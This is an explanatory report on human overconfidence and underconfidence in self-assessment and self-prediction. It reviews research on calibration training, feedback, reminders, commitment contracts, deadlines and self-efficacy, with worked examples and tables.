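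Participants with more symptoms of anxiety and depression rated their performance lower than others who did equally well. People generally gave a higher overall estimate of their performance after a block in which they had often felt sure of their answers, but this effect was weaker in those with more symptoms.

People who gave too little weight to their own sense of having done well still learned normally from feedback, including being told they were right. In some blocks, an "auditor" checked mostly correct answers, and in others mostly wrong ones. All the feedback was true, but the selection considerably raised or lowered people's overall estimates of their performance. Katyal and colleagues found no sign that this effect depended on symptoms.

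The participants came from the general population, so the results may not hold for people with a diagnosis. Far fewer questions came with feedback than without, which makes it harder to detect small differences in how people learned from the feedback, although the statistical tests favoured no difference.

This kind of underconfidence should matter most in activities such as job interviews or studying alone, where people must judge their own performance. It should matter less for something like getting up for a swim, because people can easily tell whether they did it.

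## Does calibration training work in both directions?

Calibration training often reduces overconfidence, sometimes after a single round of feedback. There is much less evidence that it reduces underconfidence, and in one test a commercial course made underconfidence worse.

The simplest method, recalibration, changes the numbers people give without changing how they arrive at them. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes practising on hundreds of factual questions and noticing a pattern, such as being right only 65% of the time when one feels 80% sure. One can then say 65% whenever one feels 80% sure. Recalibration also works for estimates that are too low. Someone who succeeds at 45% of the things to which they give a 30% chance should start saying 45%.

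Hardly anyone has made enough predictions at every level to correct each level separately. A statistician can instead fit one formula to the whole record, for example:

logit(new q) = a + b × logit(old q)

The logit of a probability q is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(q / (1 − q)). It is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. Using logits keeps the corrected forecast between 0 and 100%. The number a moves all forecasts up or down, and a value of b between 0 and 1 makes them less extreme.

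Suppose someone always says 80% but succeeds half the time. With b = 1, setting a to −1.39 turns their 80% into 50%. If someone always says 30% and also succeeds half the time, setting a to +0.85 turns their 30% into 50%. The same formula corrects overconfidence with a negative a and underconfidence with a positive a.

One person can also err in both directions. A hypothetical runner with the same record as the 100 people in section two ran on 60% of the Saturdays when the runner had forecast a 90% chance of running, and on 45% of those when the forecast was 30%. The fitted values are a = −0.03 and b = 0.20. With these values, the rule lowers 90% to 60%, raises 30% to 45%, and would lower a new forecast of 70% to 53%.

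The formula cannot correct a forecast of exactly 100%, because its logit is infinite. It also needs a long record. If someone says 80% ten times and succeeds five times, their true rate could plausibly be anything from 19% to 81%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the range narrows to 40% to 60%. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, a report to the US Office of Naval Research on work done from 1980 to 1983, warns that small samples can give people unreliable feedback about their calibration.

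Even a long record can mislead if the outcomes depend on each other. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that people who get no feedback between forecasts can expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose a runner forecasts an 80% chance of running in each of the next ten weeks, because they think there is an 80% chance that their bad knee will hold up. If it does, they will run every week, and if it doesn't, they won't run at all. Their forecasts may be sensible, but they will have run in either 100% or 0% of the weeks, and a correction fitted to that record would be badly wrong.

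### Warning everybody

Someone who hears that "people are overconfident" learns nothing about which way they themselves err. Suppose two people each have a true chance of 50%, and both respond to the warning by cutting their forecasts by 20 points:

| | Forecast | Error | Forecast after the cut | Error after the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | 80% | +30 points | 60% | +10 points |
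| Second person | 30% | −20 points | 10% | −40 points |

The cut reduces the first person's error by 20 points and increases the second's by 20, so the average size of their errors stays at 25 points. Their average Brier score gets worse, however, because the first person's expected score improves by 0.08 and the second's worsens by 0.12.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, tested eight people who had read the research on overconfidence, including themselves. They answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities had more inhabitants, and said how sure they were. All eight were underconfident, by 6.8 points on average. The experts were no better calibrated than twelve people with no training, who were overconfident by 5.7 points.

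Nobody had tested the experts before they studied calibration. But in an earlier study, similar psychologists and their staff, who knew nothing about calibration, had been severely overconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff therefore think the experts overcorrected. However, the experts adjusted better to difficulty. Their confidence rose 60% as much as their accuracy from hard to easy questions, compared with 37% for the untrained group.

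Most people may not react to a warning. The Perceptronics report reviews earlier experiments and concludes that warning people about overconfidence or urging them to be careful did not reduce it, but intensive training with personal feedback did.

### What people learn from training

In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people up to 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each session. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff took this as a sign that people had learned to make simple mental adjustments to the numbers they reported.

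Such an adjustment helps only if it goes in the right direction. Kelly and Mandel (2024) were able to check this in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, which tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. The analysts judged whether statements about city populations were true or false and said how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. They also gave population ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right number.

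Averaged over the two tests, the analysts were overconfident by 34 points on the ranges and underconfident by 12 points on the true/false statements. After the course, they were less confident on both. This greatly improved the calibration of their ranges but made them even more underconfident about the statements. Kelly and Mandel would have missed this second effect if they had tested only the ranges. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other.

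The study had no untrained comparison group, and the two tasks differ in more than the direction of the error, since the ranges test for overprecision. Still, a general drop in confidence is unsurprising given the course's content. The course's tables showed two degrees of overconfidence and only one of underconfidence, and it taught the premortem, in which people assume their answer is wrong and think of reasons why.

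Another technique in the course can work in either direction. People imagine choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if their answer is right and a wheel that pays $1,000 with a chance equal to their stated confidence. They should raise their confidence if they prefer the bet and lower it if they prefer the wheel.

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) tells organisations that calibration can be trained, like physical fitness. That may be true, but an organisation should find out whether its staff are overconfident or underconfident before buying a course.

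### Feedback on hard and easy questions

Because of the hard-easy effect, researchers can use hard questions to test whether feedback reduces overconfidence, and easy ones to test whether it reduces underconfidence. Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence*, gave 150 students 20 trivia questions that were all hard, all of medium difficulty or all easy. Half the students heard the correct answer after each question. The feedback had no significant effect at any level of difficulty, but confidence changed during the test in both groups. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy, in points:

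| Questions | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | +13.3 | +18.0 | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| Medium | −9.3 | −12.8 | −12.3 | −3.8 |
| Easy | −8.8 | −10.0 | −13.9 | −13.0 |

Overconfidence on the hard questions disappeared halfway through, while underconfidence on the easy ones did not shrink. Pulford and Colman think students could tell without help that they were doing badly on the hard questions. Those with easy questions may have suspected a trick or attributed their success to luck. But each block had only five questions, so the drop may partly reflect which questions were in the third block. Some of the underconfidence on easy questions may also come from the random error that Juslin and colleagues warn about, which feedback on correct answers would not remove.

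*Outcome Feedback Effects on Under- and Overconfident Judgments (General Knowledge Tasks)* (Subbotin, 1996) reported the opposite result. When people compared the sizes of European countries or capitals, feedback reduced their underconfidence on easy comparisons but had no effect on their overconfidence on hard ones. With questions on unrelated subjects, feedback reduced neither underconfidence nor overconfidence.

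Other experiments also produced conflicting results. Winman and Juslin (1993) found that feedback removed overconfidence about which causes of death were more common in Sweden, but did not reduce underconfidence about which of two weights was heavier. Keren (1988) found no effect on overconfidence in general-knowledge answers or on underconfidence in a visual task.

| Experiment | Effect on overconfidence | Effect on underconfidence |
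| --- | --- | --- |
| Pulford and Colman | None from feedback | None from feedback |
| Subbotin, related questions | None | Reduced it |
| Winman and Juslin | Removed it | None |
| Keren | None | None |
| Kelly and Mandel | Reduced it | Increased it |

These results don't show that underconfidence is always the harder error to correct. Feedback seems to help more when the questions are related, presumably because the answer to one helps in judging the next. If this holds for self-predictions, feedback should improve predictions about a weekly run more than predictions about unrelated projects.

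Feedback can also make people overcorrect. Pulford and Colman describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people who thought they were doing well on practice questions learned that they were doing badly, and then became underconfident.

Feedback can reduce a bias without making forecasts more accurate. In one experiment, people saw ten years of inflation figures for each of a series of unnamed countries and forecast the next year's rate. Those who learned the true rates for the first ten countries overestimated inflation by only about half as much as the others. But their forecasts also became more erratic, so their overall error was no smaller.

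Feedback made these people less overconfident about their forecasts but no better at telling easy countries from hard ones. A second experiment gave similar results, and hearing the true figure twice helped as much as hearing it ten times. Even with feedback, their confidence ratings had a Brier score of about 0.30, which is worse than saying 50% every time.

Feedback may improve discrimination. Baranski and Petrusic found that telling people whether each answer was right improved their discrimination on difficult perceptual tasks.

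### Raising and lowering confidence on purpose

Van Marcke and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence*, moved people's confidence in both directions. Students did three visual tasks, such as judging whether a display contained more red or blue dots. During training, they received invented scores suggesting that they were better than other people on one task, average on another and worse on the third. They then did each task without feedback and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. Their ratings averaged 4.79 after good scores, 4.64 after average ones and 4.41 after bad ones, although their accuracy did not differ.

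A second experiment gave students only true feedback but made the training easy, average or hard. Students were right 95%, 79% or 60% of the time during training. On later tests of equal difficulty, their accuracy again did not differ, but they rated their confidence at 4.88, 4.86 and 4.64 respectively. True feedback can therefore mislead people if the practice is easier or harder than what follows.

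In both experiments, bad results lowered confidence more than good results raised it, compared with average results. In the second experiment, easy training raised confidence by only 0.02 points on a six-point scale, while hard training lowered it by 0.22. These differences are small, but they suggest that a few easy successes may do little to raise an underconfident person's confidence.

### Listing reasons against

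In Koriat and colleagues' first experiment, people wrote down every reason they could find for and against both possible answers before choosing one. This reduced overconfidence, and most of the overconfidence that remained was in answers given with at least 90% confidence.

In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote down one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Calibration clearly improved only in the group that wrote a reason against their answer. Writing a reason for it had no effect, probably because people think of such reasons anyway. Reasons against were harder to find, and the researchers had to exclude 11 of the 66 people asked for one reason against because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons.

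The evidence since then is mixed. *Known Unknowns* (2015) lists considering the alternative as one of the techniques that have reduced overconfidence. But the Perceptronics report describes a later experiment in which listing reasons for and against an answer did not help.

On quiz questions, where people rate their confidence in their chosen answer from 50% to 100%, a reason for doubt can only lower the rating. Self-predictions run from 0% to 100%. Someone who gives themselves a 10% chance of keeping up with a class is quite sure they will fail, so a reason to doubt that forecast is a reason they might succeed, such as having a friend in the class. Listing reasons for doubt could therefore raise low forecasts, provided that people list reasons their forecast might be wrong rather than reasons they might fail. These experiments did not test whether it does.

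### Exams

Exam forecasts are closer to everyday self-prediction, because students forecast their own results. In *The Attributions of Students' Confidence Judgments and Related Feedback Preferences*, Thompson and Snow asked 215 psychology students to estimate their marks just after a midterm exam. The lowest-scoring quarter expected 62% on average and got 44%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 78% and got 82%. As with the grade predictions in section three, some of this pattern is due to luck.

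*How to undo biased self-assessments* (Krajč, Ortmann and Ryvkin, 2009) reports a field experiment and a laboratory experiment in which information improved people's self-assessments, and the least skilled improved most. One would partly expect this anyway. In Thompson and Snow's study, the weakest students had an error four times as large to correct, and regression to the mean would also shrink it.

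Kelly and Mandel's review cites classroom studies in which feedback improved students' calibration (Callender and colleagues, 2016; Saenz and colleagues, 2019) and names one exception (Foster and colleagues, 2017).

These findings don't show whether repeated feedback stops strong students from underestimating themselves. It may not, because people in the memory experiments in section three became underconfident with practice even when they learned which of their answers were right. Underconfident students may also be less interested in feedback. Thompson and Snow report this tendency, but the evidence is weak because students' average preferences did not differ with their bias.

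### From quiz questions to one's own behaviour

In *Training for calibration*, people trained in calibration improved modestly on several related tasks and not at all on two others. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of them three months to a year after their training and found them better calibrated than either the experts or the untrained group. The researchers caution that this may have been luck, because the new test happened to be about as hard as the training.

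Training can also help with predictions of future events. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice) studied 153 business students who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of the app's more challenging training modestly reduced overconfidence and made forecasts more accurate.

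None of the studies described here tested whether calibration training improves people's predictions of their own behaviour. It might teach someone to use 70% for things that happen 70% of the time. But people's forecasts about themselves closely follow their intentions, whereas their football forecasts don't depend on what they intend to do. They also don't learn from quiz questions how often they have carried out such intentions before.

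To test whether the training carries over, researchers could randomly assign people to it, have everyone forecast a month of their own activities, and compare the forecasts with what they did. They would need to report results separately for people whose forecasts were too high at the start and people whose forecasts were too low. Otherwise, a course that simply lowered everyone's forecasts could look like a success if most participants were overconfident.

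## What helps people who overestimate what they will do?

When a person's forecast q is higher than their actual chance p of doing something, a helper can try to lower q or raise p. Forecasts have proved hard to lower. Making the task easier or sending reminders can help even people who remain overconfident. Commitment contracts also change what people do, but many people sign contracts that leave them worse off.

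### Connecting past delays to the present task

People often underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks have run late. Kahneman and Tversky named this the planning fallacy and, as *Why Do We Procrastinate?* recounts, argued that it happens because people neglect how such tasks usually turn out. Somebody who plans to file their tax return three weeks early may remember that they filed the last four on the final day. But they may blame illness for one delay and a house move for another, and expect neither to happen this time.

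Buehler, Griffin and Ross (see section three for their work on completion times) also tested a remedy. Students who only recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished still made overly optimistic predictions. Other students worked out when they would finish if this assignment went like the earlier ones, then described how that might happen. Their predictions were about right on average.

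A taxpayer would have to imagine what could delay this year's return, and a different obstacle seems to come up every year. The method works only for people who have done similar tasks before and accept that those tasks are similar to the current one.

### Seeing one's own record

A simpler idea is to show people their own past behaviour. Carrera and colleagues tried this with 1,248 members of a Midwestern US gym, the same people whose memories Sial and colleagues analysed. Without payment, members forecast an average of 11.5 visits over the next four weeks but made an average of 7.2.

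Before forecasting, half the participants in the first wave of the experiment saw a graph of their weekly visits over the past 20 weeks. The graph did not change their forecasts (see section five).

In the next two waves, the researchers also asked participants to estimate their average weekly visits while looking at the graph, and told them that people in the first wave had overestimated their attendance by four visits over four weeks. This time the forecasts fell. Perceived β, the fraction of a later benefit that people think they will count when the time comes to act, fell from 0.86 to 0.78. The true figure was 0.54 in both groups, so people were still much too optimistic about their self-control.

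The researchers' formula converts these estimates into four-week forecasts of about 12.2 visits without the information and 11.3 with it. The actual number was about 8.5. These figures differ somewhat from the plain averages because the formula fits behaviour at several levels of payment at once. People who had just read that others overestimated by four visits lowered their own forecasts by about one. Perhaps they thought the warning applied mainly to other people.

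The researchers made both changes together, so nobody can tell which one worked. The warning also reaches people whose forecasts are already accurate or too low, which is the drawback described in section six.

As the model in section four would predict, lower forecasts did not noticeably change how often people went to the gym, but people did put a higher value on incentives to go. Someone who expects to go eight times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8 if they care only about the money, so if they would give up more than that, they must also value the push to go. The information raised the value people put on this push from $0.66 to about $2 for each extra dollar per visit.

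### Telling people how their plans changed

In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, information about past behaviour had a clearer effect. Each week, 209 students had to complete ten tedious tasks, each of which meant setting 19 on-screen sliders to given numbers. They divided the tasks between Monday and Wednesday evening, first on Monday morning and again on Monday evening, and a lottery decided which plan they had to follow. Before the second week's choices, about half the students read a message about how they had changed their plan the week before and how their bedtimes had differed from their predictions. They then had to write down why someone's choices might change during the day.

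The researchers wanted to know why people put work off. Two possible reasons are present bias and too much optimism about how much free time they will have. Both lead people to do less on Monday than they planned, but how they respond to learning this should depend on the reason.

Two hypothetical students, Dan and Ella, each have ten tasks to do over two evenings. As in the researchers' model, the unpleasantness of an evening grows with the square of its workload, so doing five tasks each evening seems best beforehand. Dan is present-biased, with a β of two thirds. On Monday evening he chooses the number of tasks x that minimises x² + ⅔(10 − x)², which is 4. Ella has no present bias, but her Monday evenings bring other work equal to two tasks, which she doesn't foresee. She minimises (x + 2)² + (10 − x)² and also does 4.

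| | Dan (present-biased) | Ella (too optimistic about her time) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1: planned for Monday | 5 | 5 |
| Week 1: chosen on Monday evening | 4 | 4 |
| Lesson from the message | "I give in on the day" | "Mondays are busier than I thought" |
| Week 2: planned for Monday | 5 | 4 |
| Week 2: chosen on Monday evening | 4 | 4 |
| Wants the morning plan enforced | More than before | Not necessarily |

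Dan still thinks an even split is best and still gives in on Monday evening. He has learned only that he needs someone to hold him to his plan. Ella makes a better plan and keeps to it. If the message reduces postponement, present bias cannot be the whole explanation, and if it makes people want enforcement, present bias is probably part of the explanation.

Among students who got no message, each task put off in the first week was associated with putting off an additional third of a task in the second. The message removed this association. It also made students who had put off work more willing to have their morning plan enforced. For each task they had put off, they were willing to do 0.44 more extra tasks to make enforcement more likely.

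The researchers then compared each student who had changed plans and received the message with one similar student who had not received it. They attributed 39% of these cases to optimism alone, 25% to present bias alone and 21% to both. These percentages are rough because such one-to-one comparisons are very noisy. The main result is also less certain than it looks, because only 15% of the students had put off work in the first week, and the estimates combine them with another 15% who had done more on Monday than planned.

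The students seem to have postponed less mainly because they planned less for Monday. The message therefore helped them plan realistically, but there is little sign that it got them to work earlier. A realistic plan may be very useful to somebody who has promised a colleague a draft by Tuesday, but it is less useful to somebody who wants to get fit.

On average, students went to bed 38 minutes later than they had predicted. The message made them 13 percentage points less likely to go to bed later than predicted, but they may have predicted later bedtimes, gone to bed earlier, or both.

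Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2023), in *Why Do People Change Their Work Plans?*, propose a larger experiment with at least 1,000 people. In their design, participants compete in an intelligence quiz and the winner gets easier tasks, so people who overestimate their chance of winning will also underestimate their workload. The experimenters then tell one group how they would have done against two other opponents, tell another how their work plans changed, and tell a third nothing. This would test whether correcting optimism about the workload is enough to keep people to their plans.

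A reminder of past behaviour worked on these students, while the graph alone did nothing for the gym members, perhaps because the students saw their plan next to what they did, so the message showed them an error. The graph showed only visits, and a member could look at a poor month and think the next would be better. The improved version for the gym did mention an error, though it was other people's. Buehler, Griffin and Ross also made students confront the difference between their usual record and their current plan. None of these experiments isolated the effect of comparing plans with behaviour, but anyone who keeps a record to improve their forecasts would do well to write down the forecasts too.

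### Making the task easier

Tasoff and Letzler (2014), in *Everyone believes in redemption*, asked people how likely they were to redeem a mail-in form. The expected redemption rate was 49 percentage points higher than the actual one. The researchers then tried three ways of reducing the gap:

| What they did | Reduction in the gap |
| --- | --- |
| Told people how many in an earlier group had redeemed the form | 7 points (not statistically significant) |
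| Reminded people of the deadline | 8 points (not statistically significant) |
| Made redeeming the form less trouble | 26 points |

All three raised the number of people who redeemed the form, but none significantly changed what people expected. The easier procedure therefore halved the error by bringing behaviour closer to the forecast.

This would not happen if naivete about present bias were the only problem. In section four's gym example, the person's true chance of going was 44% and their forecast was 68%. Suppose the gym moves closer, reducing the effort each session takes by 2. Their true chance rises to 61%, but their forecast also rises, to 84%, because they know that going has become easier. The gap remains about 23 points.

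In the experiment, people's forecasts hardly changed. Tasoff and Letzler take this as a sign of "weak cost-salience", meaning that people don't think much about the trouble involved when they make their forecasts. If they had barely considered the trouble, removing some of it would give them no reason to expect more of themselves. Another possibility is that people who already put their chance close to 100% had little room to raise it.

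Making an action easier does not require first persuading people that they are overconfident. Someone who intends to run before work can put their shoes by the door, and an organisation can fill in most of a form before sending it out. Neither step does much harm to people whose forecasts were accurate.

### Reminders

Reminders also help people who think they don't need them, but these people are unlikely to ask for them. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, offered 2,306 people online a bonus for completing a survey that would open two days to six weeks later and stay open for a week. Some received three reminder emails, which raised completion by 29 percentage points when the bonus was $3 or $4, and by 16 points when it was $11 or $12. The emails generally helped more when the wait was longer.

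The researchers also asked how much people would pay for the reminders. Reminder emails can be annoying, so a low price alone would not show that people undervalued them. But the annoyance is the same whether the bonus is $3 or $4, so the researchers could look at how much more people would pay when the bonus increased. If a reminder raises the chance of getting the bonus by 29 percentage points, adding $1 to the bonus should make the reminder worth about 29 cents more. People offered only 7 cents more. With the larger bonuses, the reminder should have been worth 16 cents more, but people offered only 2 cents more. Overall, people underestimated the effect of the reminders by 84%.

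People can overestimate their memory without undervaluing reminders, and someone who thinks they will probably forget may still doubt that an email would help. In practice, both errors often lead people to go without a reminder, because a reminder, like the safeguard in section four, seems to add little for someone already sure of success.

Experience may not teach people what help is worth. In another of Bronchetti and colleagues' experiments, 1,465 people judged whether a picture contained more correct or more incorrect sums, and could pay for easier pictures. They undervalued the easier pictures too. Some were then told how they had done on each kind, and those who had done at least as well on the harder pictures valued the easier ones even less. However, a handful of attempts is weak evidence of how much an easier picture helps in general.

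Planning tools have a similar problem. In a third experiment, with 1,373 students and alumni taking an online coding course, one click put three lessons into a person's calendar for the coming week. This increased the number of lessons people completed, especially early in the course. Yet some people didn't use the tool even when the researchers offered to pay them to. They may have undervalued it, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out that they simply found it a nuisance.

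The obvious remedy is to send reminders by default and let people turn them off. Reminders will be most useful for small, distant tasks that people already want to do. They help less when someone remembers a form but can't face filling it in, which may be why Tasoff and Letzler's deadline reminder had so little effect.

### Betting on oneself at the gym

Commitment contracts are meant for people who remember what they planned and still don't do it. Carrera and colleagues asked their gym members to choose between $80 for certain and $80 that they would receive only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so the only reason to choose it is to make oneself go. They offered the same choice with targets of 8 and 16 visits:

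| Target | Chose the contract | Estimated average loss per person who chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 visits | 64% | $7.91 |
| 12 visits | 49% | $18.69 |
| 16 visits | 32% | $10.51 |

Among people who wanted the 12-visit contract, those randomly assigned to it made 3.5 more gym visits on average than they otherwise would have. But 35% of them missed the target and lost the $80.

The researchers calculated the losses by weighing the extra visits against the money. For the 12-visit contract, their estimates imply that the average person who took it gained about $22 in health benefits, put in about $20 worth of extra effort and lost about $21 in missed payments. Their model predicts that 26% of people would miss the target, fewer than actually did, so the true loss may be larger. These figures judge people by what they want when they plan ahead. Someone who gives equal weight to what people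 want when they are tired and a visit is due would calculate the losses differently.

A small payment for each visit would work better than the 12-visit contract. The researchers estimate that paying everyone $1.90 a visit would raise average attendance by as much as offering the contract. Not counting the money that changes hands, the benefits would exceed the effort by $4.39 per member, compared with $1.21 for the contract. A payment per visit gives people the same encouragement every day. With the contract, people put off their visits early in the month and then have to go at the end, even on days when it is very inconvenient. However, somebody has to fund the payments, whereas a contract costs its provider nothing extra.

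The people who took the contracts were not especially aware of their weak self-control, and they did not need help noticeably more than others. The researchers also offered a contract that paid $80 only if people went to the gym *fewer* than 12 times, and 31% accepted. Of those who had accepted the contract for 12 or more visits, 43% also accepted this one, though nobody can sensibly want both. Most participants passed the attention checks, and their answers about their chances of success showed that they understood the difference between the offers. Some may have found the offers hard to value, felt they ought to say yes, or assumed that a university wouldn't offer something worthless.

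Even random mistakes inflate demand for an unpopular contract. If only 5% of people want it and one choice in ten is a mistake, 14% will choose it, and most of those who do won't want it.

### Choosing a penalty that is too small

Overconfidence can also lead people who really do want to control themselves to choose the wrong contract. Take the person from section four, who gives a later benefit of 9.66 only 55% of its weight on the day but expects to give it 84%. This time, let the effort of a session be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The person can agree in advance to pay a penalty if they stay at home:

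| Penalty for staying at home | Expected chance of going | Expected value | True chance of going | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81% | 4.55 | 53% | 3.72 |
| 3 | 100% | 4.66 | 70% | 3.39 |
| 10 | 100% | 4.66 | 100% | 4.66 |

The person expects either penalty to work every time, so they see no advantage in the larger one. If they choose the smaller one, they will go more often but pay the penalty 30% of the time, and end up worse off than with no contract. A penalty of 10 would have made them better off.

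The penalty of 3 attracts people who know they are present-biased but underestimate how much. Someone who knew their true β would refuse it and accept the penalty of 10, while someone who believed they had no present bias would see no reason to accept either.

These contracts are appealing only because the effort almost never exceeds the benefit. If the effort could reach 12, as in section four, the person would turn down both penalties to remain free to stay at home on the worst evenings. Carrera and colleagues argue more generally that few people should want such a contract if they are even moderately uncertain about the effort. This makes it harder to interpret the 49% take-up at their gym as evidence of self-knowledge.

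John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found that many savers chose penalties that were too small. The study began with 913 people in low-income areas of the southern Philippines, who made plans to save for expenses such as school fees or house repairs. A bank offered half of them an account that committed them to regular deposits and let them set their own penalty for default. Of those offered the account, 27% signed up. Of those who signed up, 55% defaulted and paid a penalty of about a day's wage.

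People offered the commitment account, including those who turned it down, saved an average of 429 pesos (about $10) more by their target date than people with no commitment. But only about 12% of those offered the account signed up and completed their plan, while about 15% signed up and defaulted.

Bad luck doesn't explain the defaults well. If illness or lost work had been the main cause, people should have dropped out at various points, but most either stopped right after the opening deposit or finished the plan. John also measured how present-biased people were and how aware they seemed to be of temptation. Among people with similar present bias, those who seemed more aware were less likely to sign up. If they did sign up, they chose larger penalties and defaulted less often, as the example above suggests.

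### Why information can reduce the demand for commitment

Telling people that they overestimate themselves reduced demand for commitment at the gym but increased it in the slider experiment among students who had put work off. At the gym, people who received the fuller information were 8 percentage points less likely to take a contract for more visits, even though they now valued payments per visit more.

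Only the gym members' contract set a target, which they had to meet by their own efforts or lose $80. Students who committed themselves faced no fine and raised the chance that the morning's plan would be binding from one in five to four in five. A lower forecast makes a binding plan look more useful, but it also makes a fine look more likely. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two groups also differed in other ways.

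People who have just accepted that they overestimate what they will do may prefer a fixed arrangement, such as an automatic transfer to savings on payday, to a bet on their own willpower. A helper should therefore be careful about what to offer them next.

### Deadlines

Deadlines are a common form of commitment. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) reported that people who had to proofread three texts in three weeks did best with evenly spaced deadlines, less well with deadlines they set themselves, and worst with only a final deadline. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the experiment with 124 people and found that deadlines made a negligible difference. About nine in ten of those allowed to set their own deadlines did so, but many participants in the experiment failed to submit some or all of the texts.

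Two earlier experiments that Hyndman and Bisin review suggest that deadlines can hurt. In one, people could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours over five weeks. More than 60% succeeded with only a final deadline, but about 40% succeeded when they also had to meet weekly targets. In the other, people with strict deadlines put off the work until shortly before it was due, misjudged how hard it would be and ran out of time.

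Having several deadlines is especially risky for overconfident people. Someone who thinks a task takes two hours when it takes four will start too late for any deadline. If there are several, they can miss more than one, and they lose the chance to catch up in the final week.

### The case for commitment

Results were more favourable among data-entry workers. According to Carrera and colleagues, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) found that workers who showed signs of inconsistency over time were more likely to choose commitment contracts, but only after repeated experience with them. The workers' early choices seem to have been partly mistakes. John describes this study as an exception to the low success rates elsewhere, and notes that the stakes were large and the workers chose cautious targets.

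This suggests offering contracts repeatedly over short periods, so that people can learn what they can keep to. A person could first count what they do over a week or two with no money at stake, then set a target. The record would also help them forecast better. But even a cautious target can leave people worse off, as the eight-visit gym contract did on average, although two thirds of members had wanted it.

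A contract can do good on balance even if most people who sign it fail, as long as success is valuable enough. John describes an earlier study in the Philippines in which smokers put money into an account that they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Two thirds of those who signed up failed, but offering the account made people 3 percentage points more likely to quit. Those who failed lost an average of 277 pesos, and the benefit of quitting is presumably far greater than that.

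Carrera and colleagues also caution that they tested one type of contract at one gym. Their results show that high take-up and more visits don't prove that a contract helps people, but they don't show that all contracts are harmful.

### Who has to know about the error?

The remedies differ in how much overconfident people need to understand about themselves:

| Remedy | What the person has to recognise |
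| --- | --- |
| Making the task easier | Nothing |
| Reminders that arrive by default | Nothing |
| Payment for each visit | Nothing |
| Reminders that people have to buy or set up | That they may forget, and that a reminder would help |
| Linking past delays to a new plan | That the past tasks resemble this one |
| Contract with a penalty | How far they are likely to fall short |

Penalty contracts require more self-knowledge than the other remedies. Knowing that they procrastinate is enough to make people want a contract, but to choose a good one they need a fairly accurate estimate of how much they procrastinate, which overconfident people lack. Anyone who offers these contracts should therefore first help people predict their own behaviour more accurately, and expect some to turn down the contract as a result.

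Somebody else usually has to provide the remedies that require no self-knowledge. A gym can pay members to visit and a lender can simplify repayment, but a person who thinks they will manage anyway won't look for either. People who want to help themselves can get some of the same benefit from arrangements that waste little time or effort if they turn out to be unnecessary. Setting a reminder takes a few seconds, so even somebody who is sure they won't need it can set one.

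## What helps people who underestimate what they can do?

People who underestimate themselves often have to try something before they find out they can do it. Succeeding seems to raise their confidence more than encouragement does, although depressed people may dismiss a success. Most studies have measured whether people's confidence went up, without checking whether it had been too low.

### Where belief in oneself comes from

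Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, proposed that people judge what they can do from four kinds of information. Take someone who doubts that they can finish a beginners' running session:

| Source | Example | Why q might rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own results | They finish a session | They have direct evidence of what they can do |
| Watching others | Another beginner of their age finishes | They think they can do what a similar person can |
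| Persuasion | The trainer tells them they will manage | The trainer may know better than they do |
| Bodily state | They learn that a pounding heart is normal | They stop taking it as a sign that they are about to fail |

Running the session can also raise p, because it is practice. The runner can learn about their own chances from a trainer's encouragement only if the trainer doesn't tell everybody they will manage.

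Bandura considered people's own results the most influential source of their confidence in what they can do. Repeated failures lower that confidence most when they come early, and less after a run of successes. In the comparisons of phobia treatments that Bandura reviewed, people who faced what they feared improved more than people who only imagined facing it. Therapists helped frightened people do this by demonstrating it first, setting graded tasks, doing the tasks alongside them and taking precautions against what they feared.

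*Unique effects and moderators of effects of sources on self efficacy*, a meta-analysis covering science subjects and other fields, also found that people's own accomplishments mattered most. The other three sources added little once the researchers had accounted for these. But this correlation does not prove that arranging a success for somebody will raise their confidence, because capable people succeed more often and have good reason to be confident.

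### What raises confidence about exercise

*What is the best way to change self-efficacy* (Ashford, Edmunds and French, 2010) combined 27 studies of programmes meant to make healthy adults more confident that they could be physically active. The average effect on self-efficacy was small, at d = 0.16. Here d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.16 puts the average participant above 56% of people who did not take part.

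The researchers then compared programmes that used a given technique with programmes that did not:

| Technique | Effect with it (d) | Effect without it (d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watching similar people | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Tailoring the programme to the person | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Goals set by the trainer | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Listing obstacles | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Tasks of increasing difficulty | 0.03 | 0.19 |

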